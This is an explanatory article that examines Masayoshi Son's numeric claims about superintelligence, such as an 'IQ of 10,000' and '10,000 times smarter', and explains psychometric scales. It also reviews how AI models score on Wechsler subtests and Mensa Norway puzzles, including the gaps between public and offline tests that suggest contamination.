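# Numbers for artificial superintelligence, and how technology leaders' AI timeline predictions are assessed

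## What is being claimed when superintelligence is given a number?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would greatly exceed human performance in nearly all intellectual domains. In a 1965 essay, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Most writers now use the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions require a wide margin over people at nearly everything, but neither gives a number for that margin.

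Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. But speakers use the term for different levels of ability. An AFP story on SpaceDaily, *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025), describes AGI as AI that would outperform people across most tasks. A Reuters story on CNN (2023) describes it as AI that surpasses human intelligence in almost all areas, which is close to what Bostrom calls superintelligence. A prediction about AGI therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the speaker is using.

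A timeline forecast is a prediction of when AI will reach a given level of ability, or of how likely it is to do so by a given date. Examples are "AGI within ten years" and "a 50% chance of AGI by 2040". The forecast "AI will be 10,000 times smarter than a person by 2035" includes both a magnitude and a date. Unless someone defines a scale on which "10,000 times smarter" has a meaning, nobody will be able to tell in 2035 whether the forecast came true.

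### Four kinds of number

Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, provides the best examples because he has used almost every kind of number over the years.

One kind of number is an IQ score. At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in February 2017, Son said that computers would have an IQ of 10,000 in 30 years, compared with 100 for the average person, according to the trade publication Total Telecom. Son was applying to computers a scale that psychologists made to rank people relative to one another.

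Another kind of number is a multiple of one person's intelligence. At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2026, Son defined artificial superintelligence as 10,000 times smarter than a human, according to a wire report that Mint carried.

A third takes all of humanity as the baseline. In October 2023 Son said that AGI would be ten times more intelligent than the sum total of all human intelligence, as CNN reported. (Elon Musk's predictions about the sum of human intelligence are of this kind too.)

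The last is a rate of gain per year, and Son's clearest figure for this is about hardware. In the written version of its 2010 "Next 30-Year Vision", SoftBank projects that computing power will grow a millionfold in 30 years, which is about 58% a year. Son gives no such rate for intelligence itself. He told CNBC in June 2026, as the news site Asianet Newsable reported, that once AI models build their successors, the result will be "exponentially smarter than all of us". Without a doubling time, "exponentially" could mean 1% a year or a thousandfold a week.

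It is easy to confuse these kinds without noticing, as Son's October 2023 speech shows. TechSpot's *SoftBank CEO says artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be here* reported that he forecast AGI ten times as intelligent as all of humanity and then, within 20 years, a superintelligence that surpasses human intelligence by a factor of 10,000. Suppose that people's intelligence can simply be added up, which is doubtful, though the phrase "sum total" suggests it. With about eight billion people in the world, the AGI would equal some 80 billion people. If the 10,000 is relative to one person, the superintelligence would be eight million times weaker than the AGI it is supposed to grow out of. Son presumably did not mean that. Either the second figure was also relative to all of humanity, or he never intended the two figures to be on the same scale.

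By June 2024, Son had changed his figure for AGI and was saying it would be one to ten times smarter than humans, as Quartz reported. He has kept his figure of 10,000 for superintelligence much longer.

### From transistors to an IQ of 10,000

In June 2010 Son gave SoftBank's shareholders a two-hour presentation about the next 30 years and the next 300, in which he compared computer chips with the human brain. According to SoftBank's account, he argued that brain cells have exactly the same mechanism as transistors, which are either on or off, because synapses also work in a binary way. He put the number of brain cells in the human cerebrum at about 30 billion and expected Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval) to take a single chip past 30 billion transistors in 2018. By 2040, he predicted, a chip would have 100,000 times as many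 transistors as the brain has cells.

That document gives no IQ, but the speech does compare people with other living things. Quartz, which revisited the presentation in 2017, quotes Son ranking them by their number of brain cells. He says humans have 30 billion times as many as an amoeba but only about 30,000 times as many as an insect, which he calls a tiny difference. In a hundred years, he went on, people would rank lower against a single chip than amoebas rank against people today. He would use the same form of argument 15 years later with a goldfish. He takes the gap in cell count between people and a simpler creature and applies it to machines and people, with people at the bottom.

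A slide deck by SoftBank (2015) uses IQ as well as transistor counts. It shows the usual IQ axis, marked from 55 to 145 in steps of 15, and puts the average person at 100, Albert Einstein at 190, Leonardo da Vinci at 205 and artificial intelligence at "IQ 10k". Leonardo died in 1519, almost four centuries before the first intelligence test. The slides also give the number of transistors on a chip as three billion in 2010, 30 billion in 2018 and three quadrillion in 2040, under the caption "1mil times in 30years".

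The transistor arithmetic mostly holds. Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so a millionfold growth in 30 years amounts to one doubling every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law. The endpoint also agrees with the 2010 vision:

3 billion × 1,000,000 = 3 quadrillion transistors

3 quadrillion ÷ 30 billion brain cells = 100,000

The middle figure, for 2018, fits less well. Growth from three billion to 30 billion between 2010 and 2018 is one doubling every 29 months. At that pace, 30 years would bring growth of about 5,600 times, and the 2040 chip would have around 560 times the brain's cell count. At one doubling every 18 months, a chip would have matched the brain in about 2015. SoftBank's three figures therefore describe slow growth up to 2018 and then a doubling every 16 months for 22 years. Neither the slides' figures nor the 2010 text includes a reason for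 the change of pace. The long-range numbers in the 2010 document are even less consistent. Son puts the chip at a million times the brain in 2100 and, elsewhere on the same page, at 100 quintillion times the brain a hundred years after 2010. The second figure is 100 trillion times the first, for a date ten years later.

Son's comparison also depends on his count of 30 billion brain cells. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review article, gives 86 billion neurons for the whole brain and 16 billion for the cerebral cortex, its outer layer. It also lists three studies of the cortex with averages from about 10 to 21 billion, and the highest individual count in one of them was 32 billion. Son's figure is therefore high for the cortex and low for the whole brain. Using 86 billion in his calculation gives the 2040 chip about 35,000 times the brain's count, while using 16 billion gives it nearly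 190,000 times the cortex's count.

Even if all these numbers are right, they do not yield an IQ of 10,000. The calculation gives 100,000 transistors per brain cell, and getting from there to an IQ requires a rule for converting transistors into intelligence. If "IQ 10,000" means 100 times the average (IQ scores can't properly be divided this way, though the slides suggest they can), then intelligence would have to grow as the 0.4th power of the transistor ratio, because 100,000 to the power 0.4 is 100. If the target is "10,000 times smarter", the exponent has to be 0.8. The answer therefore depends on which exponent one picks. Son seems to have known that something was missing. In its report on his Tokyo talk that October, the technology site Ubergizmo (2015) wrote that he accepted that computing power does not translate linearly into intelligence, and that he hoped software would advance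 as well. That hope is reasonable, but it does not supply a number.

### What the press made of it

Reports of Son's 2017 Barcelona speech disagree about the IQ he predicted for computers, which matters to anyone who wants to hold him to what he said. In *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, Pressman (2017) wrote for Fortune that a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human, which would be 100,000. A second Fortune article on the speech (Fortune, 2017) and a Total Telecom report both give 10,000 for the computer and 100 for the average human. SoftBank's own slides from two years earlier give the same two figures, so Pressman's is almost certainly a mistake.

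Total Telecom reports that Son predicted a processor would contain "30 times more" transistors in 30 years, but SoftBank's slides show millionfold growth. The reporter may have mixed up the 30 years and the 30 billion neurons. An error like this is harmless in a news story, but a grader who relied on one press report could score Son on a claim he never made, and could be off by a factor of ten or of many thousands.

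### Ten thousand times what?

In SoftBank's 2024 annual report, Son (2024) writes in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* that ASI will be ten thousand times more intelligent than humans and will arrive in about ten years. In 2015 the 10,000 was an IQ score, with the average person at 100, but here it is a multiplier, with the average person (or human wisdom, or humanity; Son's wording varies) at 1. If one treats IQ as a quantity that can be divided, the newer claim is a hundred times larger. Fortune (2024), covering Son's remarks that June, took the comparison to be with the most intelligent person on the planet.

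The 2024 message gives no calculation for the figure. Son presents it as his own view and grants that expert opinions may vary. He distinguishes ASI from AGI, which he expects in less than ten years and which he writes will be only as great as a human genius. He applies the number to something countable once, when he suggests that ASI could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. But being 10,000 times more intelligent doesn't imply causing 10,000 times fewer crashes, and he appears to have simply reused the figure from his claim about intelligence.

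The older material offers a possible derivation. If a chip had three billion transistors in 2010 and that number doubled every 18 months without a pause, it would reach 10,000 times Son's brain-cell count in 2035, close to the date in the 2024 message. The match may be a coincidence. If the claim did originate this way, "10,000 times more intelligent" means only that a chip would have 10,000 times as many transistors as a brain has cells.

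Son uses the number in two ways in the same message, which affects how his prediction can be graded. He defines ASI as AI that is ten thousand times more intelligent than human wisdom, and he also predicts that ASI will be that intelligent. Under the definition, the prediction cannot be wrong, because anything less intelligent would not be ASI. Only the date can be wrong, and Son has moved it from 30 years away in the 2017 speech to about ten in the 2024 message and about two in the June 2026 interview that Asianet Newsable summarised.

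Son offered an explanation of the 10,000 on December 5, 2025, when he met the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul. He told Lee that the human brain and a goldfish's differ by a factor of 10,000, and that in future "we will become fish" while AI takes the place of humans (AFP report, carried by SpaceDaily). *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he had used the goldfish in October 2023 to represent people who fail to embrace AI. The 10,000 had been on his slides since 2015, alongside Einstein and Leonardo, so the goldfish looks like an illustration he found later for a number he already had.

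Checking whether the human brain is 10,000 times a goldfish's requires knowing what is being counted, and Son did not tell Lee. Brain cells are the natural guess, given the 2010 speech, and researchers have counted those in several fish. They usually break the brain down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples and scale up. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) used this method on female guppies and found an average of 4.3 million neurons. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) covered 11 species, none of them a goldfish. It counted all brain cells together, so its fish should be compared with the human total of about 170 billion neurons and other cells in *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The last column below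 is simple division.

| Fish | Cells in the count | Fish brain | Human brain | Human ÷ fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | Neurons | 4.3 million | 86 billion | 20,000 |
| Medaka | All cells | 6.7 million | 170 billion | 25,500 |
| Zebrafish | All cells | 8.9 million | 170 billion | 19,000 |
| *Astyanax* surface fish | All cells | 26.1 million | 170 billion | 6,500 |
| Trout | All cells | 100.8 million | 170 billion | 1,700 |
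| *Choerodon anchorago*, a wrasse | All cells | 185.1 million | 170 billion | 900 |

*Small-scale environmental enrichment and exercise enhance learning and spatial memory* estimates only the number of cells in the goldfish's telencephalon, the front part of the brain. A pet goldfish is normally bigger than a zebrafish and often smaller than the trout in that sample, which weighed 177 grams on average, so a ratio between 1,700 and 19,000 would be unsurprising. That range includes 10,000, so Son's comparison is defensible as a rough statement about cell counts.

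The guppy's ratio can only be rough, because even the human neuron count is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the often-cited figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four male brains. With such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he could find, on five elderly women, gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. Across the full range of 61 to 99 billion, the ratio runs from about 14,000 to 23,000.

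The larger problem is inferring "smarter" from a count of cells. In the guppy experiment, females from lines that the researchers had bred for large brains had 11.9% more neurons than those from small-brained lines, and earlier tests had found the large-brained lines better at tasks such as maze learning. So more neurons went with greater ability, at least in these guppies. But Marhounová and colleagues say that a brain's processing capacity depends not only on the number of neurons, which they call important, but also on the number of connections, how densely the neurons are packed, the distances between them and the speed at which signals travel. The wrasse in the table cracks shellfish open against rocks and corals, which researchers treat as a form of tool use, and its brain contains more cells than that of a hamster nearly twice its weight. Yet when Estienne and colleagues compared wrasses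 with other fish, they found that the enlarged regions of the wrasse brain did not have a larger share of its cells. They attribute the extra size to thick bundles of fibres between regions, which a cell count leaves out.

Even a perfect count would measure only the gap between goldfish and people. Son assumes that the gap between people and a future AI is the same size. In 2010 he had a projection for the machine, though in odd units. The goldfish comparison has no measurement or projection for the AI, and its result depends on the choice of animal. By the same reasoning, AI would be 900 times smarter than people if Son had chosen wrasses, and 25,500 times smarter if he had chosen medaka.

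Son also does not seem to hold firmly to the exact figure. In October 2026 the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) published *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, an account of a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone. The interviewer brought up his figure of 10,000 times and asked whether the timetable had sped up. According to this second-hand Chinese version, Son answered that AI would be a thousand times smarter, however one defines it, and that this was beyond doubt.

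## What would an IQ of 10,000 mean on the scale that psychologists use?

The 15-point steps on SoftBank's slide come from modern IQ tests. Early tests calculated IQ as a ratio, and "100 times the average" had a literal meaning only under that method.

### Mental age

In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a set of tasks to pick out schoolchildren with learning difficulties. A child who passes what nine-year-olds usually pass, and nothing harder, has a mental age of nine. The German psychologist William Stern suggested in 1912 that testers divide mental age by actual age, and Lewis Terman used this quotient in the Stanford–Binet test of 1916:

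ratio IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

A six-year-old with a mental age of nine therefore has an IQ of 150. The same child would need a mental age of 600 to have an IQ of 10,000. A mental age of 600 has no meaning, because average test scores stop rising in early adulthood. If they stop at 18, the oldest person who could have a ratio IQ of 10,000 is a baby of about nine weeks who performs like an average adult. If an AI model's age is counted from its release, a model that matched the average adult at nine weeks would also have an IQ of about 10,000, which would fall to about 5,000 by 18 weeks if its performance stayed the same.

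The plateau also makes ratio IQ misleading for ordinary adults. An average 36-year-old with a mental age of 18 would score 50 unless the tester capped the chronological age used in the calculation. David Wechsler's adult test of 1939 popularised a replacement, the deviation IQ, which all the major tests now use.

### Ranking people against a norm group

A deviation IQ states how far a person stands from the average of a norm group, usually people of about the same age:

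IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the distance from the group's average in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Someone one standard deviation above average has an IQ of 115. No term in the formula is an amount of intelligence. The 100 comes from the older ratio IQ, in which a child whose mental and actual ages were equal scored 100.

A publisher finds the average and the spread by giving the test to a sample of the population. Pearson collected norms for the current Wechsler test for adults, the WAIS-5, in 2023 and 2024 from a sample that matched the census on five demographic variables, according to its *WAIS-5 Overview Brochure*. The sample had 2,020 people, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the Numbers* (2025), and the test covers ages 16 to 90. Within each age group, Pearson converts the points on each subtest to a scaled score with an average of 10 and a standard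 deviation of 3. The examiner adds up the scaled scores and looks up the corresponding IQ.

Under a normal curve, about three people in a sample of 2,020 would have an IQ of 145 or more, and there is only about a 6% chance that anyone would reach 160. With so few people at the top, most tests stop at about 160.

Pearson has extended its Wechsler test for children further, with tables that go up to 210 (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019, *Extended Norms*). The original norm sample had 2,200 children, and only 16 of them scored 150 or more on any of the test's composite scores. Psychologists supplied another 108 highly gifted children. These children were so hard to find that the new norms came out five years after the test. In this group, the highest full-scale IQ under the extended norms was 162, and the highest composite of any kind was 180. About one child in nine trillion would score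 210. The top of the table is therefore extrapolated from the normal curve, well beyond the scores of the children tested.

The test also can't measure ability beyond its maximum score. In Raiford and colleagues' tables, the Vocabulary subtest has a maximum of 54 points. A child who has just turned six and earns all 54 gets a scaled score of 28, which is six standard deviations above average, while an eleven-year-old with the same points gets 23. A machine that knew every word in every language would also earn 54 points.

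### How rare is an IQ of 10,000?

Because publishers fit their scores to a normal curve, any IQ can be turned into a rarity, at least on paper.

| IQ | z | About one person in |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 32,000 |
| 180 | 5.33 | 20 million |
| 195 | 6.33 | 8 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 76 billion |
| 10,000 | 660 | 10^94,592 |

The best scorer among the world's eight billion people should therefore have an IQ of about 195. Leonardo's IQ of 205 on the SoftBank slide would make him one in 780 billion, several times the number of people who have ever lived.

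For the last row, a calculator is no use, because the probability is far too small for it. But when z is large, the share of people above it is very nearly

e^(−z²/2) ÷ (z × √(2π))

With z = 660, the exponent is −217,800, so the top of the fraction is about 10^−94,589. The bottom is 1,654. The result is one person in about 3.6 × 10^94,592.

An IQ of 10,000 can't describe anyone's rank, because no population that could ever exist would have a member with that score. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a person who took the test, the highest IQ would be about 385. A machine that outscored all eight billion people would, by rank alone, have an IQ just over 195. Comparing it with the norm group wouldn't show how far it had surpassed the best person.

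This alone doesn't make the number meaningless, because standard deviations can describe things outside the population they were calculated from. Suppose that men are 175 cm tall on average, with a standard deviation of 7 cm. A building 660 standard deviations taller than the average man is then 48 metres high. No man will ever be that tall, and the normal curve gives the same absurd rarity as before, but the statement about the building is clear because centimetres exist independently of how tall men are. If intelligence had a unit like that, an IQ of 10,000 could mean something too.

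(The building is 27 times as tall as the average man, by the way, although its "height IQ" of 10,000 is 100 times the average. Even with a good unit, dividing by 100 gives the wrong multiple.)

### Why "100 times the average" has no meaning

The usual way to sort out such cases comes from the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, who classified scales by what one can do to the numbers without losing information. Leaving aside numbers that serve only as names, such as those on football shirts, he distinguished these types:

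- An **ordinal** scale gives only an order. The hardness scale for minerals is an example. Any change that keeps the order is harmless, so one could square all the numbers.
- An **interval** scale also has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. One may multiply all the values by a constant and add another constant.
- A **ratio** scale has a true zero as well, as length and weight do. One may only multiply, as in going from inches to feet.

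"Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale. Stevens's example is temperature. A rise from 10°C to 20°C doubles the Celsius number, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 50°F to 68°F.

Deviation IQ has the same defect, since its average of 100 is a convention. Psychologists use several scales with other averages and spreads, and z = 660 corresponds to a different score on each.

| Scale | Average | Standard deviation | Score at z = 660 | Multiple of the average |
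|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wechsler IQ | 100 | 15 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Stanford–Binet IQ, 1960 to 2003 | 100 | 16 | 10,660 | 107 |
| Cattell's Culture Fair IQ | 100 | 24 | 15,940 | 159 |
| T score | 50 | 10 | 6,650 | 133 |
| Wechsler subtest score | 10 | 3 | 1,990 | 199 |
| z score | 0 | 1 | 660 | none (division by zero) |

All six rows describe the same performance. The machine's score is 100 times the average on the IQ scale but 133 times the average on the T scale, so these ratios can't establish how many times as intelligent as the average person it is. "IQ 10,000" also isn't a definite level until the speaker names a test, because on Cattell's scale it would be 412.5 standard deviations above average instead of 660.

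It is doubtful whether IQ even has equal steps. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. In a later version of his table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, "standard scores" (the family that IQ belongs to) appear under interval scales with a question mark. IQ points are equally spaced only because the test publisher fits scores to a normal curve. Nobody has shown that the step from 150 to 160 is as large, in any other sense, as the step from 100 to 110. If IQ is only ordinal, "660 standard deviations above average" is as meaningless as "100 times".

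In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use Stevens's classification to design statistical software ignore old objections to it and decades of progress in data analysis. That dispute is mostly over which statistics an analyst may compute, and Stevens himself allowed that averages of ordinal scores often lead to useful results. A reader who rejects his whole scheme still has to choose between 100, 133 and 199.

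### Subtests that count something

The best reply is that some parts of IQ tests measure absolute quantities. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen noted that a tester doesn't have to mark every item right or wrong, but can count the digits a person repeats from memory or time how long a task takes (Jensen, 1986). Counts, including vocabulary size, and durations are ratio scales on Stevens's own account. In *Clocking the mind* (2006), Jensen proposed that researchers everywhere adopt an absolute scale based on mental speed. In *The theory of intelligence and its measurement* (2011), he complained that age-normed scores severely limit what IQ tests can reveal about the physical basis of cognition. So one can ask what 660 standard deviations would amount to in digits, words or milliseconds, just as one can for the height of a building.

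The answers are odd. The averages and spreads below are round numbers for illustration, but the conclusions don't depend on their being exact.

Suppose that adults can repeat seven digits on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. An IQ of 10,000 (z = 660) would then correspond to repeating 865 digits. Home computers passed that in the 1970s, so by this measure Son's forecast would have come true decades before he made it.

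Suppose that adults know 40,000 words on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000. An IQ of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the mean, so a machine would need to know 6.6 million words to reach it on a vocabulary test. That is about ten times as many as the largest English dictionaries list. A machine that knew all 600,000 or so words in such a dictionary could score no higher than 940.

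Reaction time, the measure that Jensen favoured, gives the least sensible results of all. If people press a button an average of 250 milliseconds after a light comes on, with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, a machine 660 standard deviations faster would press it 26 seconds before the light. Using the logarithm of the time avoids this, and is reasonable because reaction times have a long tail of slow responses. Each standard deviation then cuts the time by about 15%, so 660 of them leave some 3 × 10^−47 seconds, far less than the roughly 10^−23 seconds that light needs to cross an atomic nucleus.

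The two methods give nearly the same results for people. For someone one standard deviation faster than average, subtraction gives a response time of 210 milliseconds and the logarithm gives 213. But a cheap circuit that responds in a microsecond has an IQ of 194 by subtraction and about 1,265 by the logarithm. We can't use data on people to tell which method is right, because both fit that data about equally well.

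These conversions also assume that an extra standard deviation of general ability brings an extra standard deviation on every subtest. Among people it brings less. If a subtest correlates 0.5 with general ability, the expected rise is half as large, and the digit span for an IQ of 10,000 falls from 865 to 436. For a machine the correlation could be anything, since it may have an enormous memory for digits and little else. Subtests measured in absolute units, such as digits or words, can therefore be extrapolated beyond human scores only one at a time. IQ can't be, because it is a sum over subtests and there is no fixed rate for converting digits into words beyond the human range.

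### Scores with equal steps

A more technical reply starts from the items. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed a model that places people and test items on one scale, so that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On a Rasch scale, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing any item by e, or about 2.7, for weak and strong test-takers alike. In that sense the scale has equal steps, and they don't depend on how ability is distributed in the population. Some IQ tests, including the Woodcock–Johnson, report Rasch-based scores alongside the usual ones. If the Rasch model fits, the objection that IQ is merely ordinal doesn't apply to these scores.

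Calling one person's ability "100 times" another's has no meaning, because the zero point of ability is a convention. It can be set at the average item or the average person, for example. A multiple of the odds of success does have a meaning, and some rating scales for AI use it.

They also don't make 660 standard deviations measurable. When a test-taker passes every item, the model's best estimate of their ability is infinite, so the test needs items hard enough that the test-taker sometimes fails. If one standard deviation of human ability equals one Rasch unit, an item that an IQ-10,000 machine has an even chance of passing is one that the average person passes about once in 10^287 attempts. But people can guess. Ten random digits will match a ten-digit answer once in 10^10 attempts, so the answer to this item would need at least 287 digits just to keep lucky guesses from being too common,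 and it's hard to see what such a question would have to do with intelligence.

The reply is much better for performance only modestly beyond the human range. Test designers have many ways to raise a test's ceiling. They can allow 30 seconds for a problem that takes a very clever person 30 minutes, give fewer hints, or count the wrong attempts before the right one. For puzzles made of shapes that change by rules, they can generate new items by combining more rules, so that difficulty doesn't depend entirely on how many people fail. Any of these methods would show which of two machines is better when both have a perfect score on the existing test. But each method extends the scale differently, and there are no human scores in that range to show how the extended scales should line up. Two careful designers could therefore give the same machine IQs of 250 and 600 without either making a mistake.

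Even if the designers did agree and the machine got its enormous score, we might not know what else it could do. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on an IQ test can't justify assumptions about an AI system's abilities outside that kind of task. Bostrom had raised a similar worry, using an imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455. According to a reader's blog summary of his book, *Superintelligence* (2020), we would have little idea what that AI could do, and it might consist only of special-purpose algorithms for answering intelligence-test questions.

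## What do AI systems' scores on human IQ tests show?

In 2003 the computer scientists Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe published *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests*, which described a real program much less capable than Bostrom's imaginary test-taker. The program, about 960 lines of code, recognised a few common types of question, such as number series, applied a fixed method to each, and could do nothing else. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and averaged 96 over all twelve tests it was given, close to the human average. Sanghi and Dowe concluded that passing an IQ test doesn't make a machine intelligent.

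Language models are a harder case. They plainly can do other things, so a high score might be a sign of some wider ability.

### Wechsler subtests for chatbots

The verbal parts of a Wechsler IQ test can be given to a chatbot almost unchanged, because the psychologist reads the questions aloud and marks the answers against a manual. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered* describes how ChatGPT did on the Vocabulary subtest, where a person asked what a gadget is earns one point for "a thing like my phone" and two for "a small device or tool for a specific task". ChatGPT's long definitions earned the full two points, and it also reached the maximum on the Similarities and Information subtests.

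Other parts of the test are harder to adapt. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, a 2024 paper, turned items from the WAIS-IV, the previous adult edition, into prompts. All models were given the verbal and working-memory items, but only those that accept images were given the perceptual ones. No model was given the processing-speed subtests, because there was no clear way to administer them while following the standard procedure. A full Wechsler IQ includes processing speed, so this method can't produce a full IQ score.

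In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave the same edition to six models from around 2024. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and converted them into index scores, which have the same average and spread as IQ scores.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
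| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

The scales run from 50 to 150, so a third of these numbers are limits of the test rather than measurements. GPT-4 Turbo's three scores average 112. A person with that IQ usually has index scores near it, but none of this model's scores are within 20 points of 112.

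The working-memory scores are also less impressive than they look. All six models got the top score on Digit Span, a subtest that involves repeating digits from memory. The digits are still in the prompt when the model answers, so it only has to copy them, as a person could from a written list.

Because the human test did not go high enough to measure the models, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote the AIQ Benchmark, a 428-question test designed to go far beyond human limits. Its number sequences run to 1,600 items, whereas the Wechsler sequences stop at eight or nine. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored between 39% and 67% on the four memory subtests. Gemini 3.0 Flash, four models later in the study, got every question right, reaching the ceiling of the new test too.

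Results on the new questions also show that low perceptual scores from 2024, such as 50, are out of date for 2026 models. Two subtests use the same kind of algebra puzzle about balanced scales, one in words and the other in pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90% in words and 69% in pictures, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the models' architecture favours language. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the same table, solved 97% of both. Accuracy at finding the missing part of a picture, which they treat as a basic bottleneck, rose from 53% to 80% between the oldest and the newest Gemini model, though that subtest has only 49 questions, so the margins of error are wide.

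### Thirty-five puzzles from Mensa Norway

Most headlines about an AI's IQ come from Tracking AI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott. It uses a free online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one piece missing.

Lott first gave such puzzles to models as images, and they all failed. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) he explains that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly from an image that it had misread. He therefore described each puzzle in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could draw it. Every model took the test twice. ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 right answers, which Mensa Norway scores as 85, the lowest IQ it gives. Each question is worth three points in that range, so Lott extended the scale downwards:

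IQ = 85 + 3 × (right answers − 13)

Each puzzle has six options, so a model that picks letters at random gets about 5.8 answers right. The formula converts that to an IQ of 63.5, which Lott gives as the baseline. Claude 3, which came out while he was writing, was the first model to score above 100.

The formula also seems to hold for higher scores. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 got 25 questions right, which put it ahead of nine people in ten, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. The formula converts that score to an IQ of 121, which is higher than about 92% of people's. If the formula holds for the highest scores too, answering every question correctly would give an IQ of 151.

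In April 2026, Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* listed xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 145 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 141, a difference of little more than one puzzle. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* presented the rise from 136 the previous year to 150 as a sign of acceleration. But a model that scores 150 makes almost no mistakes, so later models have little room to score higher.

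Each score is the average of a model's seven most recent attempts and has no margin of error, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* (April 2025). The article also describes a prompt that asks the model to agree or disagree with a statement, but this wouldn't work for a shape puzzle and probably belongs to the political questionnaire that Tracking AI also gives to models. According to Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), Tracking AI may repeat a question up to ten times if a model refuses to answer, and it counts the latest answer, whereas an examiner would not give a person that many chances.

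*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses a stricter procedure, though it measures behaviour instead of IQ. It fixes the instructions and the order of the items, stores every raw answer, and repeats the whole battery several times in both Chinese and English. If a model's IQ score changed with the language of the prompt, that would be a warning sign, but Tracking AI's averages can't show such a change.

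### Questions the models may have seen

The Mensa Norway puzzles are online, along with discussions of the answers. If these are in a model's training data, the model may be recalling solutions instead of working them out, a problem researchers call contamination. To address this, Lott added a second test with questions that he keeps off the internet. CryptoSlate reported that it has 100 pattern-recognition questions.

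The table compares the two tests. Its April 2025 figures come from CryptoSlate and from 조's article *1등 ‘IQ 128’...지능 지수 제일 높은 AI는?* in the Korean magazine Hankyung. The November figures come from NDTV Profit's *Grok Outsmarts The Field*.

| Date | Model | Public test | Offline test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 128 | 115 | 13 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
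| April 2025 | GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Pro | 144 | 118 | 26 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 142 | 123 | 19 |
| November 2025 | Grok-4 Expert Mode | 136 | 126 | 10 |

The gap is only an indirect measure of contamination, because the offline test may also be harder, and CryptoSlate complained that Tracking AI doesn't explain how it converts answers into IQs. But a harder test should lower all models' scores by a similar amount, and these gaps range from 9 to 31 points. In spring 2026 the search engine Perplexity scored 97 on both tests, according to Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026). Some of the variation must be noise, but the rest suggests that some models benefit more than others from having been trained on the public puzzles or very similar ones.

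The choice of test can also change which model ranks highest. In November 2025, the order of the three leading models on the offline test was the reverse of their order on the public test.

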